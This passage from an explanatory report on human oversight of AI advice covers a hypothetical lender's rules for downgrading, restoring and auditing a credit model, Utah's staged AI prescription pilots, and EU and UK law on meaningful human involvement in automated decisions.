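Even a rational officer can struggle to use advice of unknown quality. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) model a person who makes a forecast and sees an AI forecast. The person knows how the two usually differ, but not how closely the AI forecast follows the truth. Byun and Wilder ask when this person can combine the forecasts in a way that is certain to do at least as well as ignoring the AI, and better in at least some of the situations the person considers possible.

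If the person knew exactly how good the AI was, any new information in its forecast would help. Without that knowledge, the answer depends on whether the two tend to make the same mistakes. Let δ be the lowest covariance between the AI forecast and the truth that the person considers possible, γ the highest covariance between the two forecasters' errors, and v the share of the variation in the person's own forecasts that is noise. For forecasts with normally distributed errors, a safe way to give the AI some positive weight exists only if

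γ < δv.

Suppose v is 0.2 and the person is sure that δ is at least 0.5. Then γ must be below 0.1. If conditions change and the person can only be sure that δ is at least 0.1, γ must be below 0.02. Even if the AI is as good as before, the person can then rely on it safely only if the two share almost no errors. Better forecasters have a smaller v, so they also need the shared errors to be small. If the errors are unrelated or tend to go in opposite directions, the condition holds for any positive δ.

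In practice, human and AI errors mostly go in the same direction. Byun and Wilder compared people's forecasts with those of two OpenAI models, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. The correlation between human and AI errors was 0.96 on 181 questions about future events and 0.22 on 43 social science experiments, where the task was to predict effect sizes. They tried several instructions to make the AI think differently from people, but only one of 12 combinations of instruction and task made the correlation negative. In that case, they told the AI to give an unreasonable forecast in the opposite direction from typical forecasters.

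They then tested what happens when the topic changes. For each topic, they found the best weights for the human and AI forecasts using all the other topics, then applied those weights to it. They compared the results with those from weights fitted to the topic itself. The table gives the average squared error, in thousandths, for some of the social science topics.

| Topic left out | Weights from other topics | Weights from the same topic |
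|---|---|---|
| Credibility of sexual misconduct claims | 20.5 | 13.3 |
| Immigration attitudes | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Race and ethnicity | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| Framing | 12.3 | 12.0 |
| Gender norms | 14.0 | 14.4 |

The borrowed weights did worse on seven of the ten social science topics and better on three. On immigration attitudes and on race and ethnicity, their error was more than six times as large. Results were mixed on the questions about future events. The borrowed weights did much better on one group of these questions, about prices, perhaps because there were more data to fit them on.

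A warning that doesn't need outcomes would help. Byun and Wilder tested whether a change in how human and AI forecasts move together predicts trouble, and found that it did not reliably do so. For example, among the social science topics, this relationship changed most for studies of representation, yet the borrowed weights did slightly better there than the topic's own weights.

The 43 experiments cover ten topics, so each comparison rests on only a few studies. A formula combined the forecasts, so the test didn't measure how people would react to the advice. It also didn't compare the borrowed weights with people alone, so we can't use it to decide when to drop the AI. But the result is still a reason for the lender to distrust its 9% figure, which describes officers and a model working together on one mix of cases. Even if both keep their separate error rates on a new mix, the combination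 may perform differently.

### Returning authority

After a downgrade, the lender has to decide when to restore the model's authority. This is easy if the alarm was false. If the lender telephones its borrowers and finds that energy prices have not affected them, the probability of a severe shift falls back towards its old level. The model has not changed and its earlier test results still apply, so the lender can restore its authority the same day.

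If something did change, the lender has to check that its repair worked. After fixing a broken data feed, it reruns the affected applications and checks that the recommendations match those for correct inputs. This check doesn't require loan outcomes. A concept shift requires retraining on outcomes from after the change. The retrained model is in effect a new one, so the lender has to test it as such before restoring its authority.

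A lack of alarms is poor evidence that a repair has worked. After retraining, the lender normally replaces the monitor's old comparison data with recent applications. The monitor then compares new cases with other new cases, so the alarms stop even if the retrained model is useless.

The better test is shadow running, with the error rate compared against a limit. At $1,000 per error, automation is cheaper than advice while the model errs on less than 11% of cases and officers with advice still err on 9%. The lender sets the limit at 10% to leave a margin. Suppose it wants at most a 5% chance of restoring a model whose true error rate is 10%, and an 80% chance of restoring one whose rate is 8%. The number of cases it needs is

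n = (1.645 √(0.10 × 0.90) + 0.842 √(0.08 × 0.92))² / 0.02² ≈ 1,300.

The model passes if it makes no more than 112 errors in 1,300 cases, or 8.6%. A repaired model that errs on 9% would also be worth automating, but would pass only about a third of the time. To give that model an 80% chance of passing, the lender would need about 5,400 cases.

Moving from suspension to advice requires much less proof. In the mild shift, advice still beat suspension when the model erred on 20% of cases. If the true error rate is 8%, the lender needs only about 60 cases to show that it is below 20%, with similar risks of a wrong answer. The lender can therefore restore the model to advice before proving that it can work alone. If the model is sound, suspension costs $60,000 a month more than advice.

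The 1,300 applications arrive in about six weeks, but their outcomes take another year. The lender can shorten the wait by testing the repaired model on loans it has made since the shift whose outcomes are already known, as long as it did not use those loans in the repair. These loans cover only firms that officers approved, so the lender also needs the small random sample of refused firms.

The cost rule sets the same threshold for withdrawing automation and restoring it. A lender that followed only this rule would restore automation as soon as the probability of a severe shift fell below 33%, and might withdraw it again the following week. Suppose each change costs $15,000 in briefing staff and rearranging their work. At a probability of 30%, automation saves only $3 per case, or $3,000 a month, so it takes five months to pay for the change. At 10%, it saves $21,000 a month. The lender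 might therefore downgrade the model above 33% but restore it only below 10%.

The same argument would justify some delay before a downgrade. But delay is safer when the model is already advisory, because evidence keeps coming in and officers still review every case. The team may also make repeated attempts at restoration. If it submits five repaired versions, all with a true error rate of 10%, and each has a 5% chance of passing on fresh cases, there is a 23% chance that at least one will pass. The lender should log every attempt and make the test harder after each failure. Someone other than the person who made the repair should approve the restoration.

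For the lender, a staged return might run as follows.

1. **Shadow running.** Officers decide unaided. The model moves on when 60 cases with known outcomes contain no more than six errors.
2. **Advisory only.** Officers see the recommendations. The model moves on when it has passed the test on 1,300 cases and the probability of a severe shift is below 10%.
3. **Partial automation.** The model decides a random tenth of the smaller loans. Officers decide the rest, so the lender can compare the two on similar cases.
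4. **Full automation.** The model decides every case within its limits of use, and officers audit a random sample.

If a new trigger occurs at any stage, the model goes back at least one step. The model owner's decision is enough to move it back, but moving it forward also requires the evidence.

### Utah's staged prescriptions

Utah has used a similar sequence to give authority to new medical systems. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the state has allowed Nolla Health's AI system to write first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review. The system treats only adults, prescribes no oral drugs and excludes severe acne. It can choose only from pre-approved treatments, according to *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026).

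The stages below follow the company's description, as quoted in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026).

| Stage | Patients | The system's authority | Review by physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100, for at least four weeks | Proposes a prescription | Two physicians approve each one before it reaches the patient |
| 2 | Up to 500, for at least eight weeks | Issues prescriptions | A physician checks every case afterwards, at least weekly |
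| 3 | Later patients | Issues prescriptions | A physician checks a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation |

ASCO AI in Oncology gives shorter intervals, with daily reviews in the second stage and weekly samples in the third. To move up a stage, the system needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

In the terms used for the lender, the system is advisory only in the first stage and makes automated decisions in the other two. The change from the first stage to the second is large, because a physician who finds a mistake in the second stage does so after the patient has the prescription. A draft Utah law of November 2026 makes the same distinction. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains that a review would count as meaningful only if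 a licensed provider evaluated the particular output for the particular patient before the patient received it.

The numerical gates are fairly weak statistical evidence. If physicians agree with 95 of the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of disagreement could still be about 10%. If none of 500 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could be as high as 0.6%. That may be enough for creams with a long safety record, but it would not be enough for a drug with dangerous side effects.

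Agreement is also not the same as accuracy. Experiments with wrong advice suggest that a physician reviewing a proposed prescription may accept it partly because it is already there. And if the system and the physicians make the same mistake about a treatment, they will agree on it every time. Utah could get stronger evidence by having some physicians prescribe before they see the system's choice, and by recording whether patients' skin improves. Agreement is faster to measure, however, and gives the state a figure within weeks.

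The gates are stricter where the risks are higher. In Legion's psychiatric pilot, the system may renew existing prescriptions but can't start or change them. Physicians review the first 250 requests before they reach the pharmacy, and the pilot advances only if they agree with more than 98%. Physicians then review the next 1,000 after those requests reach the pharmacy, and the threshold rises to more than 99%. That allows at most nine disagreements, which puts the true disagreement rate below about 1.6%. The pilot moves to monthly random samples only after passing both stages.

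An earlier pilot shows that a system can stay at the first stage for some time. Doctronic's system renews prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions. Mello's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes a plan in which physicians review the output for the first 250 patients in real time and for the next 1,000 afterwards. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that after about three months a practitioner was still authorising every request. The office had received no reports of serious safety incidents. An outside team had found possible weaknesses when users tried to trick the system, but the office thought its safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

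The state's medical licensing board did not accept that staging made the pilot safe enough. On 20 April 2026 it strongly recommended suspending the pilot, as Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports. The board and the AI office were judging the same system, but they could not use an agreement rate to decide how much risk patients should bear while the state collects evidence.

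The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also limits Nolla's permission to 12 months and to the services in its proposal. Any amendment to the proposal needs the written consent of all parties. If nobody extends the agreement, the permission lapses, so it is up to the company to justify continuing.

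## Making an independent judgement and auditing overrides

The experiments with wrong advice suggest that the invented lender's officers will miss many of the model's errors if they start from its recommendation and look for reasons to disagree. While the model is advisory only, the officers need a routine for forming their own view, and the lender needs to check whether that view improves decisions.

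### Seven steps for one application

1. Check the application against the limits of use. If it falls outside them, decide without the recommendation.
2. Examine the evidence, including something the model did not use, such as a phone call to the owner.
3. Record a provisional answer, a rough probability of default and the main reasons.
4. Look at the recommendation.
5. If it differs from the provisional answer, name what explains the difference.
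6. Decide, or state that the evidence is too weak for a decision.
7. Log both answers, the recommendation and the reason for any change.

Suppose a bakery applies for a loan. The owner mentions that a cheap energy contract ends next month, and the officer estimates the risk of default at 30%. The model's estimate is 9%, and it recommends approval. The model has no input for the energy contract, which explains the difference. The officer refuses the loan and logs the contract as the reason.

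The evidence for the first two steps is indirect. In Chiang and Yin's experiment, people relied on a model more when cases were unfamiliar, so the lender can't expect officers to become cautious unprompted. The Allegheny screeners probably corrected wrong scores because they had heard the calls. Software can do part of the first step. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends automating checks that need no judgement. The lender's system can withhold the recommendation when a firm has only one year of accounts, while the officer looks for things it can't detect, such as a previous borrower applying under a new company name.

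### Does it help to judge first?

Most of the experiments have tested the third step, and their results conflict. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) gave 150 people in Spain three criminal cases. Each case included an AI system's estimate of the probability of guilt and seven witness statements that pointed to guilt or innocence. In the last case, the estimate contradicted the statements. Of the participants who judged that case before seeing the estimate, 66.2% were right, compared with 36.8% of those who saw the estimate first.

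The people who judged first then saw the wrong estimate and could confirm or change their answer. Only 43.2% of them were then right, which was not significantly better than the other group's 34.2% at the same stage. Of the 74 people who judged first, only 10 ended up agreeing with the system, while 32 moved to a "medium" probability of guilt. The wrong advice seems mostly to have made people doubt themselves. A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, had a similar result. About 30% of each group gave the right answer in all three cases with wrong advice.

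Other studies found more benefit. In an experiment with 199 people, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways to make people think before using advice: answering first, waiting for the advice, or having to ask for it. Taken together, these methods reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation, though people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) points out that these methods also made people less likely to follow correct advice.

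Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a 2026 study in which nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, diagnosed skin conditions with an AI tool. Even the physicians deferred to the tool more when they saw its suggestion first.

Not every result favours judging first. In the heart-sound experiment by Schlicker and colleagues, people who answered first did worse in the final set. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of whether people rely on AI advice when they should. Interventions of various kinds helped in seven, did harm in five and had no explicit effect in six.

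These results are easier to reconcile if we separate the first answer from the final one. When people judge a case before seeing the advice on it, that advice can't influence their first answer, but it can still influence their final one. Agudo and colleagues therefore suggest that a third party should settle disagreements between the person and the system.

The invented lender can work out when a second opinion would be worthwhile. In the earlier example, only the officers were wrong on 80 of 1,000 applications, only the model was wrong on 60, and both were wrong on 20. Officers and model therefore disagreed on 140 applications, and when officers settled these themselves, 84 errors remained in total. If a second officer instead decides the 140 without seeing either answer and is right on 70% of them, 62 errors remain. Any accuracy above about 54% would leave fewer than 84 errors. That is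 harder to achieve than it sounds, because either the first officer or the model got each of these applications wrong. At 20 minutes each, the second opinions take about 47 hours a month.

### Showing the recommendation

The wording of advice can matter as much as its timing. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical help or the police to people in a mental health crisis. Without advice, their decisions showed no bias. When a biased system gave recommendations, both groups called the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. This bias did not appear when the advice was a descriptive flag. The lender could try showing "higher risk than most applicants" instead of "refuse".

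Another approach is to warn people which advice to doubt. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 72 physicians who had trained in using AI. The physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious planted errors. One group also saw a reminder of how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each case, which the researchers produced by averaging the judgements of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than physicians who saw the recommendations alone (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

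This is encouraging, but the trial can't show which part worked, and both parts could fail when conditions change. A benchmark result, like the 96% accuracy that misled participants in the heart-sound experiment, measures past performance. The three models behind the traffic light may rely on the same outdated information as the adviser and make the same mistake, in which case the light would show green. The lender would have to test such a warning on recent cases, just as it tests the model.

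If the adviser is a language model, the officer should also avoid telling it their provisional answer. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) found that what clinicians tell an AI system can make its advice better or worse. If an officer types "I think this firm will default" and the model replies that it probably will, the reply adds very little evidence because the officer's own view may have influenced it.

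An officer and a model may agree only because both used the same faulty figure, so agreement can be misleading even when the model has not seen the officer's first answer. Yet *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* (Bashkirova and Krpan, 2024) found that psychologists trusted AI recommendations more, and accepted more of them, when they matched expert judgement.

Some evidence supports the fifth step, explaining a disagreement. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier work in which asking people why a suggestion might be wrong reduced over-reliance. People often found the most effective designs the most frustrating, so officers may start filling in the box with stock phrases.

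Agreeing with the model should also take as much work as disagreeing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends requiring reasons for both. Otherwise agreeing is quicker, as with the Home Office tool. At the lender, an officer writes the reasons for the provisional answer before knowing whether the model agrees, so disagreeing adds only a line.

### Giving advice only when it is likely to help

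If people answer first, a system can use their answers to decide whether to advise them. Noti and Chen (2022) tested this in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* with 1,096 online workers. Each worker assessed 50 American defendants, estimating how likely each was to break the terms of their release, for a total of 54,800 predictions. The researchers had trained the advising policy on 6,250 earlier human predictions to identify when the algorithm was likely to be closer to the truth than the person.

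The table gives two scores. The linear score is 1 minus the distance between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a violation, 0 for none). The quadratic score is 1 minus the square of that distance, so large errors lower it disproportionately. The last column shows how often people adopted the algorithm's exact number when it differed from their own.

| When people saw advice | Linear score | Quadratic score | Advice adopted |
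|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.560 | 0.719 | – |
| In random cases | 0.578 | 0.755 | 68% |
| Always, after answering | 0.578 | 0.770 | 31% |
| When the policy expected it to help | 0.622 | 0.781 | 74% |
| Only when the algorithm really was closer | 0.653 | 0.825 | 72% |

The algorithm alone scored about 0.60 and 0.80. The policy showed advice in 37% of cases, and its decision on whether to show advice was correct 74% of the time. The fifth row is an upper limit because no real system has access to the outcome in advance.

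Among people who got advice at random, those who happened to get less of it were also more likely to adopt it. This stronger response is useful while the policy chooses the right advice and the right moments to show it. After a concept shift, the policy may show the wrong advice at the wrong moments to people who have learned to take it seriously.

The policy also changed the kind of mistake people made. If we count predictions above 30% as high risk, people with selective advice wrongly flagged 23% of the defendants who kept to their terms, compared with 38% for people who always saw advice. But they missed 51% of the defendants who broke their terms, compared with 42%. With 326 violators per 1,000 defendants, selective advice led to about 320 errors instead of 390. If a missed violator counted four times as much as a false alarm, as a bad loan does for the lender, selective advice would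 be slightly worse. A lender could choose a different cut-off, but it should test such a policy against its own costs before adopting it.

### Grounds for an override

People who override a formula tend to see too many broken legs, so the lender asks its officers to choose from four grounds.

| Ground | Example | What the officer does |
|---|---|---|
| Input outside the limits | The firm has one year of accounts | Sets the recommendation aside and decides unaided |
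| Decisive fact the model lacks | The owner has just lost the firm's only customer | Reverses the recommendation if the fact would settle most such cases |
| Broken assumption | Rival lenders have stopped serving weak firms | Gives the recommendation less weight and tells the model's owner the same day |
| Data error | Turnover appears in thousands | Corrects the figure and reruns the model |

Only the decisive fact is by itself a reason to decide against the recommendation. A firm outside the limits may still be a good borrower, and the model may still be right about it. Correcting a figure may not change the recommendation.

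To justify an override, a fact also has to be missing from the model's inputs. If the model already uses a firm's credit score, an officer who overrides an approval because the score is low is counting it twice. A good test is whether the officer would make the same change for every firm the fact applies to. If not, the decision is based on something else.

General unease is a weak ground for an override, but it is a good reason to spend ten more minutes on the file or to phone the owner. If the officer finds nothing, the unease should not decide the case. The officer can still report it, because several uneasy officers may have noticed a real change.

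A recent vivid case is an even weaker reason to override. Suppose a florist defaults and the officer who approved the loan wants to refuse the next florist. If 5 of the lender's last 100 loans to florists had gone bad, the new default raises the rate from 5.0% to 5.9%, which is hardly a reason to treat florists differently.

### When discretion adds information

*Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) shows how an organisation can look for signs that its staff know something the algorithm doesn't. The study used records from a randomised trial at Georgia State University, where an algorithm warned five specially trained advisers about struggling students. The students assigned to these advisers had better grades after four years and a 7% higher graduation rate after six. In their 5,269 meetings, the advisers logged which of 20 actions they took, such as correcting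 a student's schedule or suggesting career counselling.

The researchers paired students who looked nearly identical in the data and randomly swapped the advisers' actions within each pair. If the actions depended only on the data and made no difference to the student, swapping them should not weaken the link between actions and later results. Swapping weakened that link for five of the 20 types of action. These five types made up 5,615 of the 8,385 actions analysed, or 67%, and Schechtman and colleagues call them potentially "expertly targeted".

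The qualifier "potentially" is needed because the researchers also prove that records of data, actions and outcomes can't establish expertise on their own. An action may be linked to results because the adviser knew something the data didn't show, because the action had an effect, or both. Three of the five actions were associated with worse results. The advisers may have been helping students whose troubles didn't appear in the data, but the records alone aren't enough to rule out that they were doing harm. A recommended schedule was associated with students returning the next term, perhaps because students who plan to return ask for one.

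The comparison also used only what the university knew when each student enrolled. A bad grade last term would therefore count as information the algorithm lacked, even though a warning system could easily include it. The 67% is best read as an upper estimate for the actions the test could detect.

The advisers' notes strengthen the case for discretion. Advisers recorded students' money problems, career plans and family circumstances. In an example based on a real case, a student could not walk long distances, so the adviser found courses in nearby classrooms. Advisers could learn such things because they met the students, and could act on them because they had many options. A loan officer who reads a form and can only approve or refuse has less opportunity to add anything.

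The lender can run a similar test by pairing approved firms that are similar in the data the model uses and checking whether the one the officer rated riskier before seeing the recommendation defaults more often. If it doesn't, the officers' extra information probably isn't helping them predict default.

### Auditing the overrides

Suppose the model errs on 200 of 1,000 applications during a mild shift, and the officers override 180 recommendations. With only two possible answers, each override either corrects an error or creates one, so

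final errors = 200 − errors corrected + errors created.

| Errors corrected | Errors created | Final errors |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 60 | 140 |
| 90 | 90 | 200 |
| 60 | 120 | 260 |
| 36 | 144 | 308 |

The override rate is 18% in every row, so the lender can't judge from it alone whether the overrides help. The last row shows the expected result if officers picked 180 recommendations to override at random. Officers who correct 90 errors and create 90 do far better than that, since they catch 45% of the model's errors and spoil only 11% of its correct answers. But the total number of errors stays the same, because the model is right four times as often as it is wrong.

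A low override rate is just as hard to interpret. Agudo and colleagues cite figures for RisCanvi, a system that predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although just 18% of the prisoners it classes as high risk go on to reoffend. This looks like rubber-stamping, but we can't tell whether more overrides would have helped without knowing which predictions the officials would have overridden.

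The value of overrides also depends on the cost of each type of error. When an officer approves a firm that the model would refuse, a correct override saves 1 and a mistaken one costs 4, so the officer must be right more than 80% of the time to save the lender money on average. When the officer refuses a firm that the model would approve, the threshold is only 20%. If all 180 overrides in the first row were approvals, errors would fall by 60, but the lender would save 120 and lose 240.

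The lender can learn more by scoring each ground separately. Suppose the log for the first row shows the following.

| Ground in the log | Overrides | Correct | Mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data error | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Decisive fact | 60 | 45 | 15 |
| "Other" | 60 | 25 | 35 |

Without the "other" overrides, the officers would have corrected 95 errors and created 25, leaving 130 errors instead of 140. But a success rate of 25 out of 60 could be bad luck. The true rate might be anywhere from about 30% to 54%, so the lender should collect more cases before it forbids such overrides.

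The audit has to cover accepted recommendations too. In the first row, officers accept 820 recommendations, of which 80 are wrong. If a second officer re-reads a random 100 of the 820, about ten should be wrong, though the second officer won't spot all of them. To score overrides that refuse a firm, the lender needs to approve some of those firms as part of its small random sample of approvals.

### Planted errors and unaided cases

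Mitchell and colleagues recommend inserting known errors into a system's output to see whether people catch them. This test gives a result the same day, while real outcomes take a year. *The extended hollowed mind* proposes measuring how often people correct planted errors and how long they spend checking.

The lender can test whether officers catch wrong recommendations without putting real applicants at risk. Each month, it adds 20 closed applications with known outcomes to the queue, each with a wrong recommendation attached. For the test to be fair, each file must contain something that reveals the mistake. The mistake shouldn't be absurd, because that would make the officers look more alert than they are. If they catch 12 of the 20, the true share they catch could be between about 39% and 78%. Three months of tests narrow the range to about 12 points on either side of the estimate. Officers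 should know that the tests exist, and the lender must leave the planted errors out of the model's error rate.

The lender can use planted errors to test officers' attention and cases without advice to measure their skill. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), each clinician received AI advice on all but one randomly chosen case, to show how clinicians decided without it. The lender can withhold the recommendation on 50 randomly chosen applications a month. After a year it will have 600, enough to measure a 10% error rate to within about 2.4 percentage points once the outcomes are known. Officers' provisional answers also provide an estimate, but officers may take less care when they know that advice will follow.

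Unaided cases also help preserve skill. Mitchell and colleagues describe what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983: the more a system can do, the less practice people get, so they are least prepared when it fails. They recommend regular work without AI and rotation between assisted and unassisted tasks. Their position paper does not test these remedies, so the lender should track the error rate on unaided cases to see whether they work.

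People can lose independent judgement as well as practice. In Noti and Chen's experiment, people who never saw the algorithm's advice predicted zero risk 10.5% of the time, and those predictions were more accurate than their average. The algorithm never predicted zero, and people who saw its advice on every case almost stopped predicting zero, even in the answers they gave before seeing the advice. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* found that people who had worked with a biased system repeated its errors when they later worked alone.

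Suspending the lender's model therefore won't immediately remove its influence. The lender should check whether unaided officers make the same mistakes as the model, and have new officers decide applications without it for their first few months.

### Workload and the power to refuse

A real provisional judgement takes as long as an unaided decision. If the seven steps take 22 minutes, including two for the log, 1,000 applications a month take 367 hours, and the lender's three officers have 360. An organisation that brought in advice to save time can't get the full saving if its staff judge every case independently.

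In normal conditions, the lender could use all seven steps on 400 applications, including the largest loans and a random selection of the rest, and an eight-minute review on the other 600. That takes 227 hours. After an alarm, it should use all seven steps on every application, and accept new applications more slowly if the queue grows.

Managers can watch for signs of haste, such as review times that fall while agreement stays the same. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that people learn to satisfy a measure once it affects how others judge them. For example, an officer can leave a file open for 20 minutes without reading it. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend removing output targets and not giving oversight to anyone who benefits from approvals. At the lender, that rules out a bonus for the number of loans made.

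Officers also need permission to say that they can't decide. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people withheld judgement 35% of the time without AI advice and 1% of the time with it. When people with AI advice were paid for accuracy, they still withheld judgement only 7% of the time. However, payment made them more likely to override the advice, and their answers became more accurate.

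The finding matters most after conditions change, when officers may not know whether to approve or refuse an application. The lender therefore gives them a third button, "not enough evidence", which sends the application to a colleague who can ask for more documents or arrange a visit. Officers may also stop using the model for a whole group of applications until the model's owner has answered their report. Neither choice counts against them, but the lender checks how often each officer presses the button, in case some use it to avoid hard cases.

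### What only a central team can see

Each of the three officers sees about 333 applications a month and learns the outcomes a year later. If a fault at one accounts supplier corrupts 1% of applications, each officer sees three or four of them a month, and each wrong figure looks like a typing error. A central team that reads all the logs sees ten corrections to the same supplier's figures and can call the supplier that day. The Allegheny screeners seem to have missed this kind of fault.

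Judging the quality of overrides also requires more cases than one person has. If an officer has been right in 13 of 20 overrides (65%), the true success rate could be anywhere from about 43% to 82%. Neither the officer nor a manager can tell from this record whether the overrides help.

The central team should therefore run the statistical alarms, score overrides by the reason given, insert the deliberate errors, choose which cases officers judge without the algorithm's advice, and compare error rates across groups such as restaurants. It should report results for the officers as a group unless it has enough evidence about one person. The officers remain responsible for learning the facts of each case and for telling the team when something looks wrong, before there is enough data to detect it.

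## What law and supervisors require

The hypothetical lender chose to let its officers reject a recommendation and the model's owner switch the model off. Some laws require organisations to give people these powers. An organisation's duties depend on the country, the industry, and whether a person or the model makes the decision.

| Rule | Whom it covers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Makers and users of high-risk AI systems | Starts on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
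| EU GDPR, Article 22 | Organisations that make significant decisions about people by solely automated means | In force since 2018 |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | The same | In force since 5 February 2026 |
| UK duty to inquire | Public authorities | Established case law |
| US guidance SR 26-2 | Mainly banks with more than $30 billion in assets | Issued on 17 April 2026, not enforceable in itself |

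The first three rules protect people rather than companies. For the invented lender, they matter most when the applicant is a sole trader.

### The EU AI Act

In July 2026, the EU postponed the AI Act's start dates. *Article 26* on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists the new dates.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the developer (the "provider") of a high-risk system to design it so that the people who oversee it can understand its limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, particularly when the system makes recommendations, so these duties still apply to a high-risk model that only advises. The Act exempts some systems that don't materially influence decisions, but never those that profile people, as a personal credit score does.

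The Pakistan trial with AI-trained physicians suggests that knowing about automation bias may not be enough to prevent it. A training certificate is therefore weak evidence that an officer can resist bad advice.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation that uses the system (the "deployer") to follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, and monitor the system. If the deployer has reason to think the system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must tell the provider and the authorities without undue delay and suspend use. A lender that builds its own model is both provider and deployer.

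"Risk" here means risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. A rise in the invented lender's error rate from 8% to 11% might cost it money without creating a risk of this kind. If most of the extra errors were wrong refusals of sole traders from one ethnic group, the case for suspension would be much stronger. The lender could not then use its cost calculation to justify keeping the model as an adviser. The article doesn't mention shadow running, so the lender should take legal advice before it keeps a suspended model running with its output hidden from staff.

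Deployers must keep the system's logs for at least six months. Six months is too short for the hypothetical lender, which waits a year for loan outcomes and needs the logs to work out which recommendations were wrong.

### Who counts as making the decision

Data protection law treats automated decisions differently from those in which a person is meaningfully involved. Article 22 of the EU's GDPR restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, describes three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

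Unlawful automated decision-making can lead to large fines. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* describes how Uber's software deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low ratings. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, and Uber has appealed.

The UK has relaxed its version of the rule. Since February 2026, organisations may make significant automated decisions about people if they provide safeguards, with tighter restrictions on decisions that rely on sensitive data such as health records. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) lists the safeguards in Article 22C: organisations must tell people about the decision and let them respond to it, request human intervention and challenge the result. These rights do not apply if a person was meaningfully involved in the decision,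 even if AI strongly influenced it.

This gives organisations a reason to call a system advisory. Suppose the invented lender operates in the UK, lends only to sole traders and automates all 1,000 monthly decisions. The model refuses 110 applicants, 45 of whom would have repaid, and all 110 have Article 22C rights. The lender then pays an officer to click "confirm" on every recommendation, which takes about four hours a month at 15 seconds each and changes no decisions. If the clicks counted as meaningful involvement, all 110 would lose those rights.

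European regulators say in their guidelines that human involvement must be more than "a token review". *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) quotes their warning that organisations cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". The EU's highest court went further in 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA. It ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. An EU lender therefore can't assume that an officer's signature takes a score outside Article 22.

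The test in the UK statute is whether there was meaningful human involvement in taking the decision, and organisations must consider how far they reached it by profiling. The ICO, the data protection regulator, takes the view in *Meaningful human involvement* that in recruitment a person must be involved for every candidate, including those with low scores. Helping to design the scoring model isn't enough. By the same reasoning, if the invented lender's model decides 800 applications and passes 200 to officers, the lender must provide the safeguards to the 800 applicants.

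A reversible default, where the model's answer takes effect unless an officer changes it, has a similar problem. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) distinguishes people who take part in a system's work from supervisors "on the loop", who step in only when necessary. If an officer never opens a file, it is hard to see how that officer was involved in the decision.

If officers spend eight minutes on each application, rather than clicking through in 15 seconds, and may freely disagree with the model, their involvement probably counts as meaningful. But in the earlier cost example, officers with advice erred on 9% of cases in normal conditions, while the model alone erred on 8%. Moving from automation to advice could therefore give applicants slightly worse decisions and fewer rights. The lender can avoid the loss of rights by giving every applicant the same right to contest a decision,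 whoever made it.

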